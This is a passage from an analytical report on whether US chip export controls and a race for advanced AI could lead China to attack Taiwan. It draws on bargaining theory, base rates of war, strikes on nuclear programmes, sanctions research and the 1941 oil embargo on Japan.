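Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. His theory combines the liberal view that trade can promote peace with the realist view that it can lead to war, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF scholarly roundtable on his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to be cautious, because trade is making it stronger. If its leaders expect others to cut it off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to seize what they can no longer count on buying.

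Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied this to Taiwan's chips. He wrote that China relied on the island for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips and needed them to have a chance of catching up with the United States. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington was about to cut them off, they might decide to take Taiwan at once, much as Japan went to war after the American oil embargo of 1941. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, though not the Dutch machines for making them. Less than two months later, the administration's October 2022 controls cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

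China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since, which counts against any simple version of the theory in which a chip embargo leads straight to war. It is weaker evidence against Copeland's version, because the controls did not restrict most of China's trade. He also argued that China had reasons for restraint, since an attack might destroy the chip plants and sanctions as broad as those on Russia would devastate its economy. Because the theory includes pressures both for and against war, it can fit either outcome. It is therefore more useful for identifying what would raise the danger than for estimating its size.

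Copeland's account also differs from the lost-restraint argument on what happens as China learns to make its own chips. The lost-restraint argument is only that a China that no longer needed TSMC would have less to lose from a war. But it would also have less to fear from an embargo, and on Copeland's account states are most dangerous when they are highly dependent on trade and pessimistic about future trade.

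Copeland's mechanism fits an attempt to seize the fabs better than an attempt to destroy them, since the attacker wants the goods. Pham and Scholten have a good objection. Conquest could replace trade for a country that needed oil, because the oil was in the ground. TSMC, however, depends on foreign suppliers, so force would not be a workable way for China to get chips, even if it feared losing access to them.

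The two theories also differ on how much American policy can do. Copeland thinks China's expectations depend on American choices, so Washington can improve them by making better choices. If Powell is right, Beijing will probably judge a promise of future chip sales by whether it expects Washington to still want to keep it when the time comes. If Chinese leaders fear American AI more than an embargo, even a promise they trust would help only to the extent that the chips narrow the gap in AI.

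### Preventive attack in a race for AGI

The most extreme shift in power that people discuss is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on its own would more likely than not gain one. No other country could then punish it for breaking its word, so any promises it made beforehand would be worth little. One reader who had studied the same question replied to Delaney, putting the chance of gaining such an advantage below 10 percent.

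Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask how far such fears could lead to war. Their framework has four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well a preventive attack or other preventive strategy would work
- what that strategy would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

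In the worked example, the first three correspond to the fall from *p1* to *p2*, the chance of success *s* and the cost *c*. The last concerns how the rising state will use its strength. In the example, we assumed it would bargain hard.

They then consider three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to an attack. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

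This complicates the argument about Taiwan, because it makes the leader the more likely attacker. Powell's model may explain why. A country that alone has AGI is at the height of its power and expects to decline once its rival catches up. It may also have better weapons. If the United States got AGI first, the greater danger might be an American attack on Chinese AI projects, and the United States would be very unlikely to bomb the factories that make its own chips.

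RAND, an American research organisation, published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports its conclusion that attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that are behind have time to catch up. China's short lag in models fits this lower-risk scenario better than its longer lag in chips does.

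Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more worried. They point out that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, on the same assumptions, America's rivals would have good reason to stop it, so the race would raise the risk of war between great powers. Burdette and Demelash's conditions for a high risk are similar. Much of the disagreement is about how likely governments are to come to believe in such an advantage.

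### Why the fabs are a different kind of target

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI does not depend on "a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes". Taiwan's chip factories are such nodes. Spreading data centres across the United States would not protect them, and might make them more attractive targets by comparison.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that threats to attack a rival's AI projects are credible. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies much less to TSMC, whose few advanced factories are within easy range of Chinese missiles and not on American soil. The essay also objects that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be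 too poor to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. These objections apply equally to Taiwan.

### Nuclear weapons and what leaders believe

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To do that, AGI would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to overcome submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, and its thousands of uncertain steps would have to work together without a realistic test beforehand. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle its bombs in instead.

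Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. If he is right, China would not be at America's mercy even after losing the AI race outright. In the worked example's terms, *p2* would stay fairly high for anything China would risk nuclear war to protect, and *c* would be very high throughout.

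Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned great-power conflicts from "wrestling matches", which the stronger side wins, into "auctions", which go to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation. He names Taiwan as one place where such a contest could happen. China might well accept more risk there than the United States would, because it cares more about the island, and a lead in AI would not change that.

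However, this argument gives Beijing more reassurance about China's survival than about its hopes for Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies better at taking or defending territory, at least where a nuclear power does not consider its vital interests at stake. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground. An American lead could therefore make Taiwan much harder to invade, even if it did not threaten China itself. That might give a Chinese leader who cared mainly about the island a reason to invade sooner.

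Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In another chapter of the volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, fear that a rival was about to achieve this could lead to an attack. Leaders could also make the opposite mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. It describes China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless as hard to imagine. They might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself at a runaway pace.

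Being open about AI progress would therefore have mixed effects. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, and that faster, more transparent progress could be safer. But faster progress also means a larger shift in power each year, which makes war more likely in Powell's model. Delaney expects shared knowledge to reduce the risk on balance, but accepts that a government might learn something that alarms it. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

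### Can the leader reassure its rival?

Mueller sees three ways to avert an attack on AGI development: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making American AI more resilient and preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, instead of focusing solely on winning the race. For chips, resilience would presumably mean stockpiles and spare capacity outside Taiwan.

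*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) provides the most detailed treatment of reassurance. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They see two obstacles. First, a penalty for breaking the promise might look large today but trivial once AI had made the United States vastly richer and stronger. Second, American intentions could change, because new leaders take office and overwhelming power might alter what current leaders want.

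A public pledge would probably not be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to. Their other options include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They concede that such measures would probably not fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it.

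China is unlikely to be that certain. Its leaders could doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use it to trample them. Suppose they give each of these three conditions a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of being trampled is then about 22 percent. Suppose also, as in the worked example, that China's war value is 0.5, and that it expects to keep this value unless it is trampled, which would leave it with nothing. It would then prefer to wait if the chance of being trampled was below about 17 percent. If American reassurance only cut the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way, from 60 to 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 11 percent and China would wait. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a promise that China only half believed could still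 prevent a war.

Patell and Guest note that the promise need not be permanent either, if China expects to catch up later. But the restraint they describe rules out only threats to a country's survival, so the United States could keep its word and still use its AI lead to help defend Taiwan. To reassure Beijing about the island as well, Washington would have to make a promise about Taiwan's status, for instance not to use that lead to support formal independence.

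## Statistical studies of threatened states

Bargaining theory explains why a state that expects to fall behind might attack, but not how often such states do. Estimating that requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. No past case closely matches this one, which combines a race for AI, chip factories in a third territory, and a possible attacker that claims that territory as its own. Researchers have therefore counted wars and attacks in looser analogues. The estimated annual risk of war ranges from under 0.1 percent to almost 3 percent, depending on the analogue.

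### Rising and ruling powers

The best-known count is by Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who popularised the phrase "Thucydides's Trap". The phrase refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison's team judged shifts in power from standard histories, without a numerical threshold, and counted any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year as a war.

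Sixteen cases is a small sample, but if war and peace had been equally likely in each, the chance of 12 or more wars would have been only about 4 percent. If the cases are well chosen, war is probably the more common outcome.

*Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) argues that Allison's cases are not well chosen. Allison never specifies how fast or how large a shift in power has to be to count. His list includes Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since the 1990s, though all three are NATO allies. It leaves out America's replacement of France as the leading outside power in Indochina. Allison's project was considering 14 further cases, only seven of which led to war. Adding them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases. Among the cases from 1950 onwards, Hanania counts one war in seven cases.

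The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* replies that the project tried to include every case, so the usual worries about a biased sample do not arise. That defence works only if the rule for what counts as a case is clear, and Hanania disputes that it is. Hanania also objects that Allison picks states that are already antagonists and then checks how often they fight. This objection matters less here because the United States and China are already antagonists.

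*Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* divides the same 16 cases differently, by whether they involved alliances. It reports that nine of the ten rivalries with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the other six. With so few cases, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the United States' alliance with South Korea or its looser commitment to Taiwan makes war more likely.

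A bigger difficulty for the chip argument is that states afraid of decline did not start all 12 wars. In 1630 Sweden, the rising power, invaded Hapsburg-dominated Germany, partly because its king thought the Hapsburgs were trying to contain it. Allison casts China as the rising power too, whereas in the chip argument China is losing ground.

### Annual risks

To compare these counts, one has to turn them into risks per year. If a share *P* of rivalries end in war within *T* years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk *r* satisfies

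(1 − *r*)^*T* = 1 − *P*.

With *P* = 0.75 and *T* = 50, the annual risk *r* is about 2.7 percent. This depends heavily on the assumed 50 years. With 25 years *r* would be 5.4 percent, and with 100 years 1.4 percent. Past disputes have varied widely in length. Spain and Portugal settled theirs over the New World within two years of Columbus's voyage, while the Hapsburgs and Ottomans fought on and off from 1526 to 1699.

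Counting wars between nuclear-armed states gives much lower figures. The count here covers every pair of these states in each calendar year after both had the bomb, through 2025. It dates the bomb to the year of the first test for the five oldest nuclear powers, 1967 for Israel, 1998 for India and Pakistan, and 2006 for North Korea. It leaves out South Africa, which briefly had a few bombs. The total is 1,454 pair-years. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the only war is the one between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, and some estimates put its death toll below 1,000.

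Most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, were never likely to fight each other. Narrowing the class to pairs with serious disputes leaves six: the United States with Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and North Korea; China with Russia and India; and India with Pakistan. Those six account for 271 pair-years and the same single war.

| Reference class | Wars | Annual risk | Risk over ten years |
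|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's cases | 12 in 16 rivalries | 2.7% | 24% |
| Allison's cases plus 14 candidates | 19 in 30 rivalries | 2.0% | 18% |
| Cases since 1950 | 1 in 7 rivalries | 0.3% | 3% |
| Six nuclear-armed rival pairs | 1 in 271 pair-years | 0.4% | 4% |
| All nuclear-armed pairs | 1 in 1,454 pair-years | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The first three rows assume that each rivalry lasted 50 years, but some recent ones have lasted only about 30, so their annual risk should be somewhat higher than shown. The nuclear figures are based on a single war, and a conventional 95 percent interval for the six rival pairs runs from about 0.01 to 2 percent a year. Even so, the modern rows are much closer to each other than to the five-century record. Applying the 2.7 percent figure to the United States and China would require a reason to think that nuclear weapons have made little difference.

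The nuclear rows apply only if the United States would fight, though. By one common count, there were 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, so having nuclear weapons does not stop a country from fighting one without them. If Beijing expected Washington to stay out, a war over Taiwan would be in this category. All the rows also leave out actions that kill fewer than 1,000 people, which could include a quarantine or even a missile strike on a chip factory at night.

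### Do states attack because they expect to decline?

These are risks of war for any reason, and a lead in chips would add only to the part that comes from fear of the future. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 19 to 33 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. Applying that 29 percent to the table would leave a risk of about 0.8 percent a year for Allison's cases and 0.1 percent for the nuclear rivals. These figures are rough because the share might be quite different among great-power rivals than among all states.

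Lindley's databases classify some states as revisionist, meaning that they want to change the status quo, but do not record motives directly. Lindley counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked a revisionist one. By that rule a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably not count, even if fear of American AI determined its timing, because Beijing wants to change the island's status. Lindley found that the states starting these wars had, in aggregate, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which suggests that being weaker does not reliably hold back a frightened state.

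Lindley starts from wars and looks for the motive, but the question about China is whether having the motive makes war more likely. Lemke tested this in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) by defining a measurable preventive motive, checking how often it was present when wars were fought, and estimating its effect. He found that the motive was common but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) had likewise concluded that power shifts only sometimes lead to war. It argued that authoritarian leaders in decline have preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. This would make Beijing more likely to attack than Washington, the reverse of what Burdette and Demelash suggest about a race for AGI.

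Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, saw measuring expectations as the main difficulty, because leaders act on how they think the balance of power will change, and data on the power states actually had may not capture that. They therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's power, and used the forecasts to estimate its chance of winning a future war. When a state's estimated chance rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This test is close to the mechanism in Powell's model, so its result deserves more weight than Lemke's, at least on whether an effect exists.

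This research is much less informative about how big the effect would be for China. Wars are so rare that a large relative increase can still leave a small risk. If alarm about AI doubled the annual risk for the nuclear rivals, the risk would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Bell and Johnson's finding is also about attacks on the state that is growing stronger. In the chip argument that state is the United States, so the finding does not cover an attack on Taiwan meant to slow America down.

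Measuring power is a further problem. The standard index that Lindley describes combines total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. China has more people than the United States, makes far more steel and uses more energy, so on an index like this the United States is the state in decline. Such an index also doesn't measure a lead in AI chips.

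The size of the expected shift in power also seems to matter. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a laboratory bargaining game in which a rising player made offers that a declining player could accept or fight. The odds of winning a fight moved towards the rising player between two rounds, and smaller shifts led to fewer preventive wars. The experiment avoids the selection problems of historical cases because the researchers set the shift themselves, but losing money in a game is a poor substitute for risking nuclear war.

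*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) concludes from a formal model that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. AGI could clearly be such a shift. But the paper's historical test, which extends Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992, supports a different prediction, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

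States have sometimes attacked a rival's technology before the rival could use it, and these attacks resemble bombing chip factories more closely than general wars do. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation by the target or international condemnation did not reliably stop them.

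One measure of threat was violent conflict between the two states. Its coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a later reproduction using the original data and code produced the same numbers. In a logistic model, a coefficient of that size would multiply the odds by about 17, with a wide 95 percent interval from about 2 to more than 100.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, goes through the cases. By the time of writing, states had attacked nuclear facilities in non-nuclear countries more than a dozen times, but mostly during wars that were already under way. In peacetime, Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iraqi sites in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. The cases where a government thought about it and held back are more numerous:

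- The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.
- The Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969 and South Africa's in the 1970s.
- India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other's in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid that was called off at the last minute.
- Egypt, Libya and South Korea also had plans or hopes of this kind.

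Counting by pairs of states, and grouping Britain's role in 1998 with America's, about three of these cases led to a peacetime strike and nine did not. Among cases where a government seriously considered an attack, one in four is quite a high rate. This rate is not an annual risk, and nobody knows how many other states felt threatened but never made a plan.

Taiwan meets some of the conditions that Fuhrmann thinks make attacks likely, but not others. An attacker needs a good chance of success, and success is easier when the target has one main chokepoint, as the nuclear programmes in Iraq and Syria did. TSMC's most advanced factories are close to being such a chokepoint. But all the non-nuclear states whose programmes were attacked had undemocratic governments, and Taiwan is a democracy. Fear of a wider war also helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea. This is slightly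 at odds with the statistical finding that retaliation does not deter, but it seems the better guide where the retaliation could be nuclear. The only actual attack Fuhrmann cites on a state that already had nuclear weapons came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during a war and missed.

Later events suggest that the danger continued after 2000, when the data end. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They struck Iran again in 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions*. Both times, though, nuclear-armed states attacked a state without nuclear weapons. China also has reasons to keep Taiwan's factories intact, while no state that attacked a rival's reactor had reasons to preserve it.

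### Sanctions and later disputes

If export controls are a kind of economic sanction, research on what usually follows sanctions may be relevant. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) tested whether sanctions replace military force or lead to it. They found that the use of force became significantly more likely after a sanction, particularly when a democracy had imposed it. They argue that a democratic government commits itself in front of its voters but also comes under pressure to choose sanctions that cost its own country little. Such sanctions do little to convince the other side that the government is serious, so the dispute continues and the government finds it hard to back down.

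This theory is about how the state imposing sanctions ends up in a fight, whereas the chip argument requires the sanctioned state to attack a third party. *Sanctioning violence* (2011), which used data on pairs of states from 1914 to 2000, did examine third parties but found nearly the opposite pattern. A state was more likely to have a military dispute started against it when other countries had sanctioned it. Neither study is much help in judging whether a sanctioned China would attack Taiwan.

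The studies also define conflict broadly. A militarised dispute can be a threat or a display of force, so some of China's routine grey-zone pressure on Taiwan could already qualify. Lindley's databases contain about 2,300 militarised disputes and 79 major wars.

Sanctions and disputes may also be correlated because governments tend to sanction states with which they already have hostile relations. Suppose that a tenth of all pairs of states are hostile and have a 5 percent annual risk of a dispute, while the rest have a 0.2 percent risk. If governments sanction half of the hostile states and none of the others, and sanctions have no effect, the average sanctioned pair would still have about 11 times as many disputes per year as the average unsanctioned pair. Researchers can adjust for past hostility if they can measure it, but U.S. officials' private fears about China's military plans, which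 helped to bring about the chip controls, are not in any dataset.

Sanctions that go into force are a selected group in another way, because targets willing to give in often do so when threatened, which leaves the disputes that are harder to settle.

### Trade and chokepoints

Many cross-country studies associate trade with fewer military disputes. Pham and Scholten think the kind of trade matters more than the amount. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its large energy trade, and then found other buyers. Pham and Scholten argue that a country selling $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics is in a stronger position than one selling $10 billion of ordinary steel, which buyers can replace.

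*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the academic article behind their argument, tests it by examining whether each international crisis escalated. The article uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records the conditions present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. It concludes that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can unintentionally make war more likely.

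That is moderate evidence that chokepoints help, but the method does not yield a figure such as "20 percent less risk". It could also overstate the effect of supply chains, because countries that share complex ones tend to be rich and have similar interests, and are often allies, all of which could keep crises from escalating. On the other hand, if supply chains prevent some quarrels from becoming crises, a study of crises will miss part of their effect. Pham and Scholten say that intact chains do not guarantee peace over Taiwan. They think chokepoints are best at deterring a full-scale war, and could deter a blockade or grey-zone pressure if governments made clear in advance which Chinese actions would bring retaliation.

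*Globalization & Conflict* examines violence near 12 shipping straits and canals. Being close to one is associated with more violence when trade openness is below 0.534 on the paper's scale, and with less violence above that level. This fits Copeland's view that trade protects against conflict only under the right conditions. However, the paper covers sea lanes, which can't be relocated the way chip factories can.

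### Wars that never enter the data

Governments rarely disclose attacks they decided against. India's cancelled raid and Kennedy's interest in bombing Chinese nuclear sites became known, but other cases presumably did not, so the true rate is probably lower than one strike for every three abandoned plans.

Other omissions could lead these studies to understate the danger. In the model presented in *When do power shifts lead to war*, a state decides against a large, visible build-up if it knows that this would provoke a preventive attack. The most provocative shifts in power would then never happen, and the data would contain mostly shifts that rivals could tolerate. If so, the finding that declining states seldom attack may not hold when a country goes ahead with something its rival finds truly alarming.

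The United States is going ahead with its AI build-up fairly openly. By the model's logic, this suggests that Washington does not expect China to attack over it. Washington may be right, either because the shift in power is smaller than AI enthusiasts think or because nuclear deterrence works, but it may also be mistaken about what Beijing believes. The model also allows for war by mistake when a build-up is hard to observe, because a rival may strike on suspicion. This is a bigger worry with algorithms than with data centres.

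## Historical cases: embargoes, denial and rising rivals

Individual histories can show how frightened governments reasoned and what they tried before turning to force, which counts of past wars do not. Three of the six cases here ended in a war or an air strike. Japan's decision in 1941 needs the most detail because it is the usual comparison for the chip controls. Copeland made the comparison in 2022, and The Spectator's *America's chip war with China* called the chip embargo "every bit as aggressive" as the American ban on oil sales to Japan.

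### The embargo on Japan

Japan invaded China in 1937 and by 1940 was stuck in a war it could neither win nor bring itself to end. The United States opposed the war but sold Japan much of the metal, and most of the oil, that Japan was fighting it with. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, describes how Washington cut off these supplies in stages:

- January 1940: the United States withdrew from its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan.
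- July 1940: it banned sales of high-octane aviation gasoline, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron.
- September 1940: it banned all scrap iron. In the same month Japan signed a military alliance, the Tripartite Pact, with Germany and Italy.
- December 1940 and January 1941: it added iron ore, steel, copper and other metals. Japan got 80 percent of its copper from the United States.
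- 26 July 1941: it froze Japanese assets, as Japan moved troops into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies.

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. In his *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets*, Roosevelt (1941) said only that the freeze put trade with Japan under government control, not that it would stop oil sales. According to Record, Roosevelt meant to let smaller shipments continue, and told his interior secretary that he would keep a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then". But officials led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused every licence and currency permit. Britain and the Netherlands imposed freezes too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.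 When Roosevelt found out in August that no oil was moving, he left the cut-off in place.

Historians disagree about how accidental the oil embargo was, though Tokyo faced the same embargo either way. Lehmann (2009) argues that it was deliberate and grew out of a policy that went back to the years after the First World War. If Record is right, it shows that officials who apply export controls can turn limited pressure into a complete embargo without the president having chosen one.

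The embargo took Japan's leaders completely by surprise, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar history from the Japanese side. They had hoped to manage the quarrel over Indochina by negotiation. Yet the US Army historian Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that on 2 July they had resolved not to let the possibility of war with Britain and America deter them, so they had accepted the risk of war in principle without foreseeing what would bring it on.

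### How long the oil would last

Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil to keep the fleet at war for a year and a half. Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even if civilian use was strictly rationed. Record puts the reserve at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. These figures probably cover different stocks and uses, but they all imply that Japan had at most two years of oil.

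At the end of October the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, presented a forecast for a war beginning in December. *Shift of Emphasis* gives the expected output and stocks in millions of tons, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| | Output after seizing the southern oil fields | Stock at end of year | Implied consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | – | 8.40 | – |
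| First year | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 |
| Second year | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 |
| Third year | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 |

If Japan fought without capturing any oil fields, it would run out of oil after about 16 months. If it captured them on schedule, it would still finish the second year with only 11 days' supply. If it waited until March to attack, it would keep burning oil in the meantime, and the board expected it to run short by the middle of the second year and be unable to go on fighting. The forecast also assumed that Japan could replace the ships it lost, but losses exceeded construction by the end of the second year of the war.

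The navy had a second reason to hurry. In late 1941 its tonnage was 70 percent of the American total, and the Japanese projected that this would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Officers who already thought war inevitable saw the oil shortage and the falling ratio together as a reason to fight at once, though the shortage alone might have been a reason to settle. Record describes their reasoning as the logic of preventive war.

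### From the embargo to Pearl Harbor

Major decisions went to imperial conferences, where the emperor usually sat in silence and approved what ministers and service chiefs had already agreed. The conference of 6 September set a time limit for diplomacy. In the translation published as *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if there was no prospect of its demands being met by early October. Morton notes that Prince Konoye, the prime minister, apparently did not take this wording as a decision for war, but General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, did.

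Nagano recommended that Japan prepare to attack, even though he was very pessimistic about a war. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), he said that Japan would find it difficult to oppose American forces by the second half of 1942. He also said that it had no way to subjugate its enemy or break the enemy's will, and that it most wanted to avoid a long war. He argued that quickly seizing bases and raw materials would at least allow Japan to survive one. Other leaders hoped that Germany would defeat Britain, or that Americans would tire of the casualties.

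In late September the army and navy chiefs demanded a decision by 15 October. They wanted most of the southern campaign finished by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked from the north. When ministers met at Konoye's house on 12 October, the foreign minister still thought an agreement was possible, according to the Japanese archive JACAR. Two days later Konoye asked Tojo to give way temporarily on the troops in China. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him as prime minister.

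Neither Japan nor the United States would compromise on China. By the end of 1941 the Japanese army had suffered 180,000 dead and 425,000 wounded there. Washington would not restore trade until Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, and Japanese leaders feared that further demands, over Manchuria and even Korea, would follow.

On 5 November an imperial conference approved two final offers. Under the first, Japan would keep troops in parts of northern China, Mongolia and the island of Hainan for a "suitable period", which Morton says meant about 25 years. Under the second, Japan would withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and restored trade, and the United States would not obstruct Japan's efforts to settle the war in China. American officials drafted a temporary truce but abandoned it, and on 26 November they called again for Japan to leave China. Japan's leaders approved war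 at a meeting on 1 December, where the foreign minister could not say for certain whether the American demand included Manchuria.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later, mainly to keep the American fleet away from its invasion of Southeast Asia. It is hard to say how much the embargo contributed to this. The army had wanted to expand southward since 1936, and Record thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. But *Shift of Emphasis* reports that in the first half of that year Japan did not expect an all-out war with the United States and Britain soon, and that the embargo virtually forced it to plan one. So the embargo at least brought the war forward. Without it, Japan might also have moved south more slowly, or without attacking American territory.

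### How far the comparison with chips goes

In both cases, an ambitious Asian power depended on supplies that the United States could block. The richest alternative source lay nearby, in a territory that the United States had not formally promised to defend. Washington tightened its controls step by step, and the rival tried to become self-sufficient. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* uses the parallel to argue that the chip controls are necessary but dangerous.

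Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 also suggests that China might attack Taiwan even if doing so seemed foolish. Acheson believed that year that no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Several Japanese leaders more or less agreed that a long war would end in disaster, but they attacked anyway because they thought the alternatives were worse.

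The largest difference is that Japan's oil was running out, and its planners could work out roughly when the fleet would stop moving. Chips keep working for years, so China's total computing power can grow every year under the controls, even while it falls further behind America's. Japan's falling share of naval tonnage is a closer match for the gap in compute, because it was also a relative decline. But the warship forecasts came on top of an oil shortage that would halt the fleet by a roughly predictable date, and Beijing faces no such date under the chip controls.

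The freeze was also much broader than the chip controls, which leave most of China's trade alone. China has means of retaliating that Japan lacked, and a government that can use them to bargain has less need of war. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that in August 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

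Captured oil fields were also worth more to Japan than captured chip factories would be to China. Suzuki expected the southern territories to yield some oil, rubber and metals in about six months and to be fully usable after two years. China could not use TSMC's factories in the same way, for the reasons Pham and Scholten give.

Nuclear weapons affect the comparison in two ways. Japan could hope for a limited war in the western Pacific, whereas China would have to consider from the first day that the fighting might turn nuclear. But China can also threaten the American homeland, which Japan could not, so its leaders might have more reason than Tojo had to hope that the United States would stay out.

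The Japanese case lends some support to the seizure and closing-window arguments, because Japan went to war to get oil and because its position was getting worse. It lends no support to the idea that China would wreck Taiwan's factories to slow American AI, because Japan did not attack the Dutch East Indies to deprive the United States of oil. The United States produced 63 percent of the world's oil in 1940.

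### Germany and Russian rearmament, 1914

In 1914 Germany's generals feared Russia's growing military strength, though no embargo threatened Germany. The Russian army was due to expand by around 40 percent by 1917, and new railways towards the German border would let it mobilise faster. That would make Germany's war plan unworkable, because the plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, while Russia was still mobilising.

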